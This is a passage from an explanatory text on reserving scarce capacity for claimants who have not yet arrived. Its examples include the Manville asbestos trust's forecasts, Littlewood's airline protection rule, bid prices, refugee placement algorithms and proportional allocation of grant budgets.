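| 5 | 4.8 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 4.5 |

Over the five years, refusals nearly halve while the number of people who go without care nearly doubles. A manager who watched only the refusals would think the service had improved. How fast the reserve shrinks depends on the assumed rate of discouragement. With no discouragement, the reserve would stay at six, which is still too small.

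### Correcting for people who were turned away

The simplest remedy is to record requests as well as visits, including unanswered calls and abandoned online forms. Somebody has to remove duplicates, since one patient may call three times.

If the clinic has no record of refusals but knows on which days it ran out of slots, it can still correct for them by treating a full day as "six or more" calls rather than six. Suppose that over ten days it filled all six urgent slots on four days and saw a total of 24 urgent patients on the other six. The average is 4.8 visits a day. To estimate the average number of calls, the clinic looks for the value that gives the largest product when it multiplies the probabilities of the exact count on each day with slots to spare and of at least six calls on each full day. If calls follow a Poisson distribution, that value is about 5.4 a day.

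This correction depends on the assumed distribution. If calls come in surges, demand on the four full days could have been far higher than the formula allows for. If every day is full, the data put no upper limit on average demand, because any high enough average would fit. The clinic could reserve extra slots for urgent patients on a few random days and count how many come, though this would leave fewer routine appointments.

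None of these methods can count people who have stopped calling or never called. To estimate their number, the allocator needs evidence from outside its own records, such as surveys of illness or counts of eligible households. If a third of eligible households miss a benefit, as with France's minimum income, then for every 1,000 households that receive it, about 500 more are eligible but do not. But the share may be quite different among people who cannot read the form, so applying the general figure to them is a guess.

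An estimate of need also doesn't predict how many people will ask, because that depends on how easy it is to ask. The actuary Biggs (2003) testified to the US Senate about a proposed national fund for people harmed by asbestos. Her firm had raised its forecast of claims for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, to about 41,000. She explained that publicity and the prospect of claiming outside the courts with free legal help would lead more of the victims to apply. An allocator that simplifies its application form should raise its forecast for the same reason.

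### The Manville trust

American asbestos funds have been forecasting absent claimants since the 1980s, and the oldest fund's forecasts were badly wrong. Johns-Manville, then the largest producer of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 facing a mass of lawsuits. Asbestos cancers take 15 to 40 years to develop, so many of the people the company had harmed were not yet ill. The bankruptcy plan set up the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust to pay present and future victims, who could no longer sue the company.

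In *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*, Lederer (2005), the trust's chief financial officer, reports that the plan's 1986 disclosure statement predicted 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the trust's life and enough money to pay them all in full. The trust opened in 1988 and received more than 100,000 claims within 12 months.

At first the trust paid 100% of each claim's settlement value in order of filing, according to the research organisation RAND's history of asbestos trusts. People who feared a late place in the queue rushed to recover what they could. According to the U.S. District Court's *In Re Joint Eastern & Southern Dist. Asbestos Lit* (1991), by May 1990 the trust had committed its current assets to a small portion of the claims and could pay nothing to the vast majority of injured people. The trust cut its payment rate from 100% to 10% that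 year. The courts also froze payments, except to people in extreme ill health or financial hardship, so most claimants received the 10% only after a settlement in 1995. The settlement gave future claimants a permanent representative and required regular reviews of the rate.

Claims surged again in 2000. Weinstein and Lifland (2002), the two judges who supervised the trust, observed in *In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig* that about 150,000 claims arrived in that year and the next, more than the maximum originally forecast for the trust's entire life. In June 2001 the trust halved its payment rate to 5% of a claim's value. Lawyers for the present claimants and the representative of the future ones contested the cut but accepted it as an interim measure. A mesothelioma claim that the trust valued at $200,000 now paid $10,000 instead of $20,000.

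The trust has raised the rate from 4.3% to today's 5.1%, as the law firm Goldberg Segalla reported. The Lanier Law Firm's *Johns Manville* dates the change to 2021. By 2026 the trust had paid over $5 billion to more than a million claimants, according to *Johns Manville & Asbestos* by Motley Rice, a law firm whose members advise the trust. That is at least ten times as many people as the 1986 plan expected.

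The figures in Lederer's testimony show that the forecasts changed greatly over two decades. Each covers claims from about its own date onward, with the first running to 2009 and the last to 2054.

| Year of forecast | Central forecast of claims | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 45,000 | 30,000 to 120,000 |
| 1986 | – | 83,000 to 100,000 |
| 1993 | 302,000 (trust's consultants); 317,000 (court's panel) | – |
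| 1995 | 511,000 | – |
| 1997 | 550,000 | – |
| 2001 | 1,422,000 | 748,000 to 2,685,000 |
| 2005 | about 900,000 | 600,000 to 1,500,000 |

Lederer compared three of these forecasts with the claims that had arrived by 2005. Cancer claims exceeded the 1993 forecast by 77% and the 1997 forecast by 40%, but fell 8% short of the 2001 forecast. Claims for other diseases exceeded the 1993 forecast by 163% and the 1997 forecast by 12%, but fell 22% short of the 2001 forecast. In December 2001 a lawyer for the claimants told the court that the projections "have always been too low". Within four years the 2001 forecast had proved too high, mainly because filings fell sharply once the trust tightened its medical criteria and lowered the value of most non-cancer claims.

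### Why cancer claims were easier to predict

Weinstein and Lifland separately consider how many people will fall ill and how many of those will file a claim. For cancer, forecasters could estimate both fairly well. The risk rises with the amount of asbestos inhaled, so epidemiologists can estimate future cases from past exposure at work. Strict federal regulation began in the 1970s, and by 2002 the pool of potential cancer claimants had stopped growing.

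Most other claims involved scarring of the lungs or thickening of the tissue around them. Some of these conditions are disabling, but many cause no symptoms and show up only on an X-ray. Law firms advertised for clients and organised mass screenings, and electronic filing let them submit many claims at almost no cost. The number of claims therefore depended heavily on what lawyers could earn from them. The diagnoses were also uncertain. Two doctors working for the trust re-examined a sample of cases and, in about 41% of them, found no disease or a milder one than the claimant had reported.

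Forecasters had no medical model for these diseases, so they often multiplied the expected number of cancer claims by the past ratio of other claims to cancer claims. That ratio was unstable. Between 1995 and 1999, 88% of claims were for diseases other than cancer, or about seven for each cancer claim. In 2001 the share was 94%, or nearly sixteen for each cancer claim. Even a perfect forecast of cancer claims for 2001, multiplied by the old ratio, would have predicted fewer than half of that year's other claims. A machine-learning model trained on the filings of the late 1990s would have learned the same ratio.

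The cancer forecasts also missed people. The epidemiologist Alexander Walker's 1983 forecast left out women, foreign claimants and people with cancers other than mesothelioma and lung cancer. Lederer thinks such claims probably did not exist in meaningful numbers at the time. They did later, and these groups were still hard to forecast in 2005.

The Manville trust's own rules also affected filings. Claims rose in 2003, probably because people hurried to file before the stricter criteria took effect. Refusals at the invented clinic had the opposite effect, leading people to give up. A forecaster therefore has to predict how people will respond to the rule based on the forecast.

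### When the forecast cannot be trusted

Walker identified the main danger in 1983, warning that the total could exceed 600,000 if large numbers of people with only minimal changes on their X-rays filed claims. About 573,000 non-cancer claims came in over the period. His warning was in effect a stress case, an unfavourable but possible future, and the planners gave it too little weight. Lederer concluded that seemingly extreme events deserve more consideration because they sometimes happen quickly.

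For the 2001 forecast, the trust asked its consultants for several projections, each with a subjective probability, and they produced eight. The one closest to the weighted average had only about a 17% chance of being right, so a plan based on the average would have relied on an outcome that probably would not happen.

The 2001 range shows why the payment rate matters. Suppose all claims are equal and the fund earns no interest. If the fund sets its rate for 1,422,000 claims and 2,685,000 arrive, the money runs out and nearly 1.3 million people get nothing. If it sets the rate for 2,685,000, everyone is sure of a payment, but each payment is only about half as large. If only 748,000 people then claim, 72% of the money will be left over, and the fund can use it to top up earlier payments. However, people with a fatal disease may not live to receive the top-up.

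Starting low is still easier to correct than starting high. The J.T. Thorpe Company Successor Trust, one of the funds in RAND's survey, first paid 18.5% and later raised its rate to 38%. In 2007 it paid $13.4 million on past claims to account for changes in the rate. A cut usually falls on the people who come later. Manville's 5% applied to claims filed after about October 2000, so earlier claimants kept payments at twice that rate. Funds were still making such cuts in June 2023, when the Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust reduced its rate from 8% to 7% after reviewing its claims (*Notice of Payment Percentage and DCP Adjustments*, 2023).

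A clinic cannot add appointments to a day that has passed, but it can reserve enough slots in advance to guarantee a minimum result however many urgent patients call. Suppose the clinic with 20 slots, where a routine visit is worth 1 and an urgent visit 4, has no forecast of urgent calls. If it protects eight slots and no urgent patients call, it scores 12 out of a possible 20, or 60% of the hindsight benchmark. If 20 or more call, it scores 44 out of 80, or 55%. Any number in between also gives at least 55%. First come, first served guarantees only 25%, because on the worst day it scores 20 out of 80. The drawback of the reserve is that on an ordinary day, when five urgent patients call, three slots go unused.

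Even a rough range improves on this. If the clinic is confident that no more than ten urgent patients will call, it can protect five slots and be sure of at least 70% of the benchmark. The worst case is a day with ten calls, when the clinic scores 35 out of 50. The clinic should also test what happens if the range is wrong. On a day with 15 calls, its result would drop to 54% of the benchmark.

A minimum reserve that the forecast cannot reduce also slows the cycle of refusals and shrinking forecasts. If the clinic in the earlier table had never protected fewer than six slots, it would have seen 4.6 urgent patients a day in the fifth year instead of 3.5. Calls would still have fallen from 8 to 5.2 a day, because six slots were too few from the start.

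## How many slots or machines to hold back

In the last example the clinic protected five slots because it knew only that no more than ten urgent patients would call. If it knows how likely each number of calls is, it can aim for the highest average score instead. Airlines solved this problem in the early 1970s using the chance that late claimants will use each reserved unit and the value of serving them compared with that of serving the people already asking.

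### Littlewood's rule

The airline BOAC, now British Airways, had begun selling cheap "earlybird" seats to passengers who booked at least 21 days ahead, so it had to decide how many seats to hold back for people who would book late and pay full fare. *Revenue Management* (McGill and van Ryzin, 1999), a survey of forty years of research on airline booking, traces the answer to Ken Littlewood of BOAC. In 1972 he proposed accepting discount bookings as long as their value exceeded the expected revenue from future full-fare bookings.

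Suppose the airline already protects five seats and is considering a sixth. A protected sixth seat earns the full fare only if at least six full-fare passengers book late, so its expected value is the full fare multiplied by the chance of that. Selling it today earns the discount fare for certain. The airline should therefore protect the seat if that chance is greater than the discount fare divided by the full fare. Each further seat is less likely to be used than the one before, so the airline can consider them in order and stop at the first that fails this test.

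In symbols, if *D* is the number of higher-priority claimants still to come, the protection level is the largest whole number *y* for which

P(*D* ≥ *y*) > lower value ÷ higher value.

The formula does not include total capacity. A clinic with 40 slots should hold back as many as a clinic with 20 if both expect the same urgent calls, provided that neither has fewer slots than the formula recommends holding back. McGill and van Ryzin similarly note that airline booking behaviour varied so much between flights that no fixed percentage of seats could suit them all.

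The rule extends to more than two classes. *Example of Protection Level Computation* works through the case of a plane with four seats and fares of 10, 5 and 4, where the passengers paying least book first. The best policy reserves two seats for passengers who pay 10 and a third for passengers who pay either 10 or 5. Average revenue is 24.2, compared with 20.1 if the airline sells seats in order of arrival. A clinic could set levels the same way for emergencies, urgent cases and routine visits.

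### Six slots for an average of five callers

In the 20-slot clinic, a routine visit is worth 1 and an urgent one is worth 4, so the ratio is 0.25. The table uses a Poisson distribution with an average of five urgent calls a day.

| Protected slot | Chance that an urgent patient uses it | Expected value if kept | Average daily score if the clinic protects this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 0.735 | 2.94 | 30.25 |
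| 5th | 0.560 | 2.24 | 31.49 |
| 6th | 0.384 | 1.54 | 32.03 |
| 7th | 0.238 | 0.95 | 31.98 |
| 8th | 0.133 | 0.53 | 31.51 |

The sixth slot passes the test and the seventh narrowly fails, so the clinic should protect six. That is more than the average number of callers because protecting one slot too few loses more than protecting one too many. If a protected slot stays empty, the clinic loses a routine visit worth 1. If an urgent patient calls and no slot is left, it loses 3, the difference between an urgent visit worth 4 and the routine visit that took its place.

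If the clinic protects six slots, about 1.5 go unused on an average day unless it releases them before closing, and it turns away one urgent patient about every two days. Its average score is 32.0, compared with 20 for first come, first served and an average of 35 for the hindsight benchmark.

A small error in the number of protected slots has little effect on the score. Protecting seven would lower it by only 0.05 a day, and protecting five by about half a point. The pattern of arrivals has a larger effect. With the earlier mix of quiet days averaging two urgent calls and busy days averaging eight, the rule protects eight slots. If the clinic learned each evening from a flu bulletin which kind of day was coming, it could protect three slots before a quiet day and ten before a busy one, raising its average score from 29.8 to 32.2.

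### The value of an urgent visit

Booking records can supply the probabilities, but somebody has to decide how much more an urgent visit is worth than a routine one. The clinic should protect five slots if an urgent visit is worth twice as much, and eight if it is worth ten times as much. With five protected slots, the clinic turns away about nine urgent patients every ten days and leaves about nine slots empty. With eight, it turns away about one urgent patient and leaves 31 slots empty over the same period.

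The size of the reserve also depends on the disputed question of whether absent people count for less. Someone who agrees that an urgent visit is worth 4, but gives an absent claimant half the weight of a present one, would put 2 into the formula and protect five slots in this clinic, only one fewer than the six protected under equal weight. At a quarter of the weight, an urgent visit would count for no more than a routine one, and the clinic would hold back no slots.

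A cloud company can calculate the ratio from its prices. At the usual discounts on spare GPUs, an hour of low-priority use brings in 10% to 40% of the full price. If the company can't reclaim machines once they are in use, it should keep holding back GPUs for full-price customers until the chance that those customers will use the next one falls to that ratio.

The rule also maximises an average, which suits airlines better than clinics. McGill and van Ryzin justify it by arguing that an airline makes booking decisions millions of times a year, so its good and bad luck largely cancel out. A clinic's good and bad days affect different people, and a patient turned away on Tuesday gains nothing if the clinic holds back the right number of slots on Wednesday. A clinic that wanted to turn away urgent patients on no more than one day in twenty would need to protect nine slots. Under Littlewood's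 rule, that would be the right number only if an urgent visit were worth at least 15 routine ones.

### When the rule's assumptions fail

Most early versions of the rule assumed that lower-value customers book first, that demand in one class is independent of demand in another, and that nobody cancels, fails to show up or books for a group. Each of these assumptions is sometimes false in clinics. Still, McGill and van Ryzin cite simulations in which the rule worked well even when some higher-paying passengers booked early, and in which applying it several times before departure did as well as a more complex method. The usual shortcut for several classes, which applies Littlewood's rule to them in pairs, works reasonably well with typical airline demand but can perform arbitrarily badly with other patterns.

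Censored demand is a greater danger because it makes the rule's forecast too low. McGill and van Ryzin describe a method that adjusts the protection level directly, without a separate forecast or a correction for missing requests. This method can work because even censored records show how often late claimants used up the whole reserve.

A simple version for the clinic would raise the protection level by 0.3 after any day on which urgent patients filled every protected slot, lower it by 0.1 after any other day, and round the result to a whole number. These steps balance when the reserve fills on one day in four, which matches the ratio of 0.25. The level would stay around seven, which scores almost as well as six. In the invented clinic whose reserve shrank every year, the six protected slots would at first have filled on about four days in five, so this method would have enlarged the reserve.

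### Charging each request for what it displaces

With many classes or locations, separate protection levels become hard to manage. An allocator can instead give each unit a *bid price* equal to the unit's expected value to later claimants. Nobody pays this price. The allocator grants a request if the request's value is at least as high as the bid price.

In the clinic, the bid price of a slot depends on how many are left. It is 0.95 when seven are left, so the clinic accepts a routine patient, but it rises to 1.54 when six are left, so the clinic refuses the next routine patient. Bid prices also handle patients who fit neither class. A patient whose visit is worth 2 could have a slot when six are left but not when five are left, because the bid price is then 2.24.

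If a request uses several resources, the allocator adds up their charges. Suppose a scan is worth 1, and the charges are 0.7 for the scanner and 0.6 for the radiographer's time. The scan is worth more than either charge but less than their total of 1.3, so the allocator should refuse the request.

Requests for several units at once need more care, because each unit taken makes the next more valuable. Suppose eight slots are left and a family wants three routine visits or none. The charges are 0.53, 0.95 and 1.54, which add up to 3.02, just over the family's combined value of 3, so the clinic should decline. If it simply multiplied the first charge by three, it would get 1.6 and wrongly accept. The same mistake could be serious on a computing cluster where most jobs ask for eight GPUs at a time.

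Airlines usually estimate bid prices by assuming that demand will exactly equal its average, finding the best allocation, and calculating how much one more seat would add to its value. McGill and van Ryzin find it surprising that this works so well. In the 20-slot clinic, this method would protect one slot too few, five instead of six, even if the clinic recalculated the charge after every booking. The error arises because the method ignores the chance of a busier day than average.

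### Placing refugees before the next family arrives

Refugee agencies face a version of this problem when they assign families to dozens of towns. Each town has a fixed number of places for the year, and officials must assign each family before they know who will come next. There are enough places for everyone, so the agency decides which places to keep for later families who would benefit more from them.

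Suppose two towns each have a place for one family. The first family has a 50% chance of finding work in town A and 45% in town B. The next family, which has not yet arrived, would have a 60% chance in A and 20% in B. A *greedy* rule gives each family the best place still open, so it sends the first to A and the second to B, for an expected 0.7 jobs. Sending the first family to B instead lowers its chance by five percentage points but raises the second family's by 40, for an expected 1.05 jobs.

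Bansak and Paulson (2020), in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, tested several rules on 1,175 cases that an American resettlement agency had placed in about 40 locations in 2016. A case is an individual or a family. Their *minimum-discord* rule provides for later arrivals by simulating them. When a case arrives, the computer

1. draws ten possible sequences of future arrivals from the previous year's cases;
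2. finds the best assignment of everyone, including the present case, for each sequence;
3. sends the present case to the location that it received most often.

Historical placements achieved 69% of the employment in the hindsight benchmark, barely more than the 67% from random assignment. The greedy rule reached 81% and the minimum-discord rule 95%. Most of the remaining gap arose because the mix of arrivals changed over time. When the researchers shuffled the arrival dates to remove that change, the minimum-discord rule reached 99.5%.

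The rule also created uneven workloads. Similar families often arrive together, and it tended to send them to the same place, so each location was idle about 18% of the time and otherwise had an average backlog of about 15 cases. A second version that also tried to even out the workload cut waiting by 88% but lowered employment by 2%.

All these percentages come from a model's predictions of who would find work. They show how well each rule copes with unknown arrivals if the predictions are right, but not how many more refugees would actually get jobs. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates the danger with simulated refugees for whom no assignment could beat a random one. The usual evaluation method still reported gains of around 60%. The optimiser tends to choose places where the model overestimates the chance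 of finding work, and the evaluation misses this because it relies on a model with similar errors.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from real placements. It reports a randomised trial in which the Swiss migration authority used the minimum-discord rule between January 2020 and June 2023. A tool called GeoMatch recommended a canton for about half of 2,000 cases. For the others, the recommended canton was chosen at random under identical quotas. Placement officers followed 97% of the recommendations without knowing which kind they were seeing.

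Over three years, adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of months. The algorithm raised that share by 2.2 percentage points, or about 10% (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33 points). The gain was 3.9 points among cases placed in 2022 and 2023. For earlier cases it was indistinguishable from zero, probably because the model was trained on data from the labour market before the pandemic. The trial tested the predictions and the forward-looking rule together, with no comparison group placed by a greedy rule, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from keeping places for later arrivals.

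Bansak and colleagues report that agencies have also piloted tools of this kind in the Netherlands, the United States and Canada. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) report that the Dutch government has implemented GeoMatch, and argue that the government should reconsider the deployment until it has addressed their ethical concerns about the tool.

### Who pays for the higher total

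A rule that maximises total employment can give one group all the worst places. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two groups of 50 people and two towns with 50 places each. Members of group A have a 90% chance of work in the first town and 70% in the second, while members of group B have a 20% chance in the first and 10% in the second. Sending all of group A to the first town and all of group B to the second gives the highest total, 50 expected jobs. Splitting both groups evenly between the towns gives 47.5, a loss of 5%.

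Under their method, policymakers choose a fairness rule as if they knew all the arrivals in advance. The method uses that rule to calculate a minimum average chance of employment for each group, then adjusts the bid prices to steer better places towards groups that would otherwise fall short. On American and Dutch data, fairness guarantees of this kind reduced total employment by about 1% to 5%.

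Small groups need extra protection. If only a few people from some country arrive in a year, the best places for them may be taken before they arrive, and a method that relies on averages guarantees them little. Freund and colleagues therefore hold some capacity in reserve at every location and occasionally give a member of a struggling group the best place available. With these changes, every group approximately met its minimum in their tests.

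A group's average can still hide unequal treatment of similar people. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (En, Faenza and colleagues, June 2026) describes two nearly identical refugees. An algorithm might send one to a city with good jobs and the other to a remote area, because it is saving the last place in the city for an ideal match who may come later. The second refugee alone is then worse off because of the reserve.

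Their remedy is to assign people who arrive in the same batch by lottery. The more alike two people are, the less their expected outcomes may differ, and identical people must have equal prospects. For a given strictness, the best fair allocation provably achieves at least a fixed fraction of the value of the best unrestricted one. Their algorithm learns the bid prices as people arrive. Its regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of batches, so the average loss per batch shrinks over time. In tests on survey data from refugee households in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia, the algorithm came close to the best result possible with hindsight.

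This lottery, like others among present claimants, does not protect people who come later. Someone who arrives in June may still have much worse prospects than an otherwise identical person who arrived in May.

### Why reserves helped one hospital and hurt another

Simulations of two hospital departments seem to give conflicting results on whether reserves work. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A discrete event simulation approach for reserving capacity for emergency patients*, modelled a CT scanner at West China Hospital, where about 131 emergency patients arrived on a typical Wednesday. The average wait was 53.9 minutes without a reserve and about 30 minutes with one. Sun, Tierney and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, modelled heart scans at a children's hospital at Stanford. Every scheme that assigned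 rooms and staff to particular patients in advance led to longer waits than serving patients as they arrived.

At West China, emergency patients already went ahead of everyone else and waited about two minutes with or without a reserve. Without one, they took slots already promised to other patients, and the delays spread through the day. When the hospital held 135 slots for them, it promised fewer slots that emergency patients would later take. The average wait fell from 97 minutes to about 55 for outpatients and from 78 to about 44 for inpatients, while the scanner examined only 1% to 2% fewer people. These waits are measured from the appointment time, so they exclude any extra days spent waiting for an appointment.

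The reserve of 135 slots is not the best size for the weights Luo and colleagues chose. They gave an idle slot twice the weight of a slot of overtime, so the hospital should protect a slot only if the chance of using it is above two-thirds. That gives a reserve of about 126. With the weights reversed, the formula would give a figure close to 135. The simulated improvement doesn't depend on 135 being the best size.

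The Stanford simulation had no emergencies, and all 38 daily patients had appointments. A reservation tied a specific patient to a specific room and *sonographer*, the specialist who performs the scan. If that patient was late or the previous scan overran, the room and sonographer could sit idle while other people waited. At West China, by contrast, any emergency patient could use any reserved slot.

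Two of the better Stanford policies reserved one room and one sonographer for fetal scans, then opened them to everyone once the day's fetal patients had been seen. They ranked with the policies that served people on arrival. The two studies are compatible, because reserving capacity for a class of patients can help a clinic handle uncertainty about who will come, even though reserving it for a named patient makes the schedule more fragile.

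A newer simulation also supports holding back slots in family practice, where many patients turn up without an appointment. Schmitz, Comis and Büsing (2026), in *Robust mask-based appointment scheduling in primary care practices*, designed weekly templates that divide a doctor's time between appointments and walk-ins. The doctor can switch templates when demand changes. Compared with scheduling systems from earlier research, the templates halved failed appointment requests and cut rejected walk-ins to a third.

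### What clinics do

Doctors often reserve less than advisers recommend. *Ten years later* (Breton, Gaboury and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 999 family doctors and 107 nurse practitioners in Quebec, where health bodies had promoted faster access to appointments for a decade. Fewer than half planned to keep at least 20% of their consultation time for urgent or semi-urgent needs. The share across the province may be lower, since the survey went to clinics that had shown an interest in the project.

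A 20% target is easy to remember but suits some clinics better than others. In the 20-slot clinic, it would protect four slots, which is right only if an urgent visit is worth between 1.4 and 1.8 routine ones. To choose a better number, a practice has to know how many urgent patients usually ask for a slot. Fewer than one in five of the Quebec respondents planned the coming year's supply and demand, and Breton and colleagues note that clinicians there lacked the data to see how long their patients were waiting.

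## Dividing a budget by giving each claimant a fraction

A grant fund, unlike a clinic, can give an applicant part of what she needs. It has to decide what fraction of each request to meet without knowing how much later applicants will need.

If the fund knew the total need, it could give everyone the same fraction. Manshadi and colleagues propose doing the same with a forecast in place of the unknown part. Under their rule, *projected proportional allocation*, each claimant receives

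remaining supply × claimant's need ÷ (claimant's need + expected later need),

but never more than they need. The allocator updates its forecast after each request. It needs only the average total still to come, not the order of later claimants or the probability of every possible total.

### A grant fund with 100 to spend

Suppose a fund has 100 to give away and three people apply in turn.

| Applicant | Money left | Need | Expected later need | Award | Fill rate |
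|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 60 | 90 | 100 × 60 ÷ 150 = 40 | 2/3 |
| Second | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 × 60 ÷ 90 = 40 | 2/3 |
| Third | 20 | 30 | 0 | 20 × 30 ÷ 30 = 20 | 2/3 |

First come, first served would have given the three applicants 60, 40 and nothing.

The fill rates are equal because the forecasts were right. If the third applicant turns out to need 60, she still gets only 20, a fill rate of one-third. If she needs nothing, 20 is left unspent, although the first two applicants could each have used another 10. Earlier awards are final, so the last applicant bears all of any shortfall discovered after them. Learning of the need sooner spreads the shortfall across more applicants. If the fund had learned before the second award that the third applicant would need 60, it would have given the second and third applicants 30 each.

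A late applicant can also do better than the earlier ones. If the third applicant needs only 20, she gets all of it. Manshadi and colleagues considered a stricter version that caps each claimant's fill rate at the lowest so far, which would give her 13.3 and leave 6.7 unspent. They preferred the original because the stricter version systematically disfavours whoever comes last.

### Two measures of fairness, and a third

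Manshadi and colleagues judge a rule by the fill rate of the worst-off claimant, which they calculate in two ways. *Fairness after the fact* is the expected lowest fill rate. They find the lowest fill rate in each possible course of events, then average these. *Fairness beforehand* is the lowest expected fill rate. They average each claimant's fill rate over all possible courses of events, then take the lowest average.

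Suppose two people each need 100, and the fund tosses a coin to decide who gets its whole budget of 100. Each has an expected fill rate of one-half, so the beforehand score is 0.5. But one of them always gets nothing, so the score after the fact is zero. Splitting the money equally scores 0.5 on both measures. Manshadi and colleagues put more weight on fairness after the fact because a pandemic or a hurricane happens once, and the people affected see only one outcome. The beforehand measure is still useful for detecting bias against a particular claimant, such as the last.

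Both measures give a claimant who needs nothing a fill rate of 1. Averbakh and colleagues object that this can hide the complete neglect of a group that rarely appears. Suppose one group always needs one unit, while another needs 100 units one day in a hundred and nothing otherwise, so their average needs are equal. A rule that never gives the second group anything still scores 0.99, both beforehand and after the fact. Averbakh and colleagues instead divide each group's expected allocation by its expected need, which gives the neglected group a score of zero.

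The measure used affects how much to keep for an absent claimant. Suppose the first applicant needs 100 and there is a 50% chance that a second applicant who also needs 100 will follow. The table compares three ways of dividing a budget of 100.

| Award to the first applicant | Left for the second | Expected lowest fill rate | Lowest expected fill rate | Lowest ratio of expected award to expected need |
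|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 66.7 (projected proportional allocation) | 33.3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 (first come, first served) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The three score equally on fairness after the fact. Projected proportional allocation scores highest on fairness beforehand, but only because the second applicant counts as fully served whenever she stays away. When she comes, she gets half as much as the first applicant. Keeping 50 for her therefore scores highest on the third measure. That measure suits a food bank that repeats the same allocation every day, because averages then describe what each group receives. It is less suitable for a one-time emergency.

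### The most that any rule can guarantee

When supplies are short, even an allocator that knew the total need could not satisfy everyone. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, Manshadi and colleagues compare each rule's score with a benchmark, the fill rate that would be possible if total need were certain to equal its average. In the last example, average need is 150 and the budget is 100, so the benchmark is two-thirds. No rule can raise the expected lowest fill rate above one-half, or three-quarters of the benchmark, because anything the first applicant gets beyond 50 comes out of the second applicant's share.

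The same reasoning works for any number of claimants, *n*. Suppose a hurricane could hit up to *n* towns, one after another, before turning out to sea, and each total from 1 to *n* is equally likely. Each damaged town needs an amount *d*, and the total supply is *S*. When a town asks for help, the allocator cannot tell whether that town is the last.

1. If exactly *k* towns need help, the lowest fill rate is no higher than that of town *k*.
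2. The awards to all *n* towns cannot exceed *S*, so averaging over the *n* possibilities gives an expected lowest fill rate of at most *S* ÷ *nd*.
3. Average total need is *d*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2. With certain need, the fill rate would be *S* divided by that amount.
4. The first figure divided by the second is (*n* + 1) ÷ 2*n*.

With *n* claimants, when expected need is at least (*n* + 1)/*n* times supply, no rule can guarantee more than (*n* + 1)/(2*n*) of the fill rate when need is certain. This limit is three-quarters for two claimants and 55% for ten, and it approaches one-half as the number of claimants grows.

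Projected proportional allocation reaches this limit by controlling the ratio of expected need to remaining supply. In the grant example, that ratio was 1.5 before each award (150 to 100, then 90 to 60, then 30 to 20). An unexpectedly large request raises the ratio and a small one lowers it, but the ratio does not tend to rise if the forecasts are right on average. The rule therefore doesn't give early claimants money at the predictable expense of later ones. Manshadi and colleagues work backwards from the last claimant to prove that the expected lowest fill rate cannot fall below the limit. With three applicants and an expected need of 150, the fund can guarantee an expected lowest fill rate of two-thirds of two-thirds, or 0.44, no matter how the applicants' needs are related.

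The rule also gives the best possible guarantee of fairness as judged beforehand, and that guarantee does not depend on the number of claimants. When expected need equals supply, Manshadi and colleagues put it at three-quarters of the fill rate that would be possible if need were certain. It rises to the full rate when expected need is at least twice supply. Both guarantees use this comparison instead of the hindsight benchmark because no rule can guarantee a constant share of what hindsight would achieve as the number of claimants grows.

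### When a fixed fill rate does better

A simpler method is to announce one fill rate in advance and pay every claimant that fraction of their claim until the money runs out. FEMA began this way in the pandemic, allocating a fixed percentage of states' estimated needs. Claimants can easily understand this rule, and it sometimes protects the last claimants better.

In the earlier example, the fund has 100 and the first two applicants need 60 each. Suppose the third is equally likely to need nothing or 60. Under projected proportional allocation, the lowest fill rate is two-thirds if she needs nothing and one-third if she needs 60, an average of 0.5. A fixed fill rate of five-ninths gives 33.3 to each applicant who needs 60, so the lowest fill rate is 0.56 in both cases. But this leaves 33.3 unspent if the third applicant needs nothing, compared with 20 under the proportional rule.

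The fixed rate works here because total need is fairly predictable. It is either 120 or 180, so its standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, is 20% of its average. Manshadi and colleagues show that when expected need equals supply and this percentage is below 30%, the best fixed rate can offer a stronger guarantee than projected proportional allocation. A fund with many independent applicants often meets the 30% condition. If it has 100 applicants, each with a standard deviation as large as their average need, the standard deviation of total need is only 10% of its average. The best fixed rate then guarantees an expected lowest fill rate of about 0.69, while the proportional rule's general guarantee is just over 0.5. The proportional rule may do better than that in practice, because its guarantee also has to cover erratic demand.

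When need is erratic, the best fixed rate can guarantee as little as 41% of the fill rate that would be possible if need were certain. A fixed rate also cannot adjust to new information. Suppose the budget is 100, and a tiny first request reveals whether one or two applicants, each needing 100, will follow, with both cases equally likely. Projected proportional allocation gives a single applicant the whole 100 and two applicants 50 each, so the lowest fill rate averages 0.75, while no fixed rate can do better than 0.5.

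Hassanzadeh and colleagues would adjust a reserve for uncertain need in the opposite direction. Their rule also replaces unknown future needs with averages, but they found that this holds back too much. They therefore subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each expected need. If the grant fund subtracted half a standard deviation, it would count the third applicant's expected need as 15 instead of 30 and give the second applicant 48 instead of 40. The adjustments differ because Hassanzadeh and colleagues maximise a measure based on the product of all claimants' satisfaction, which depends less on the worst-off person than the lowest fill rate does.

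### Medical supplies in a simulated pandemic

To test the rules on erratic demand, Manshadi and colleagues simulated an epidemic spreading from the first to the last of four towns in a line, each with 1,000 people. Infections peaked about three weeks apart. Each town's need depended on its peak number of infections, and the allocator had to decide how much to give each town before seeing the later peaks. Supply equalled the average total need, but the standard deviation of total need was 66% of that average.

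The table shows the average lowest fill rate over 1,000 simulated epidemics. In two of the tests, the researchers deliberately gave the allocator a wrong forecast.

| Rule | Accurate forecast | Need overestimated by about 25% | Need underestimated by about 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
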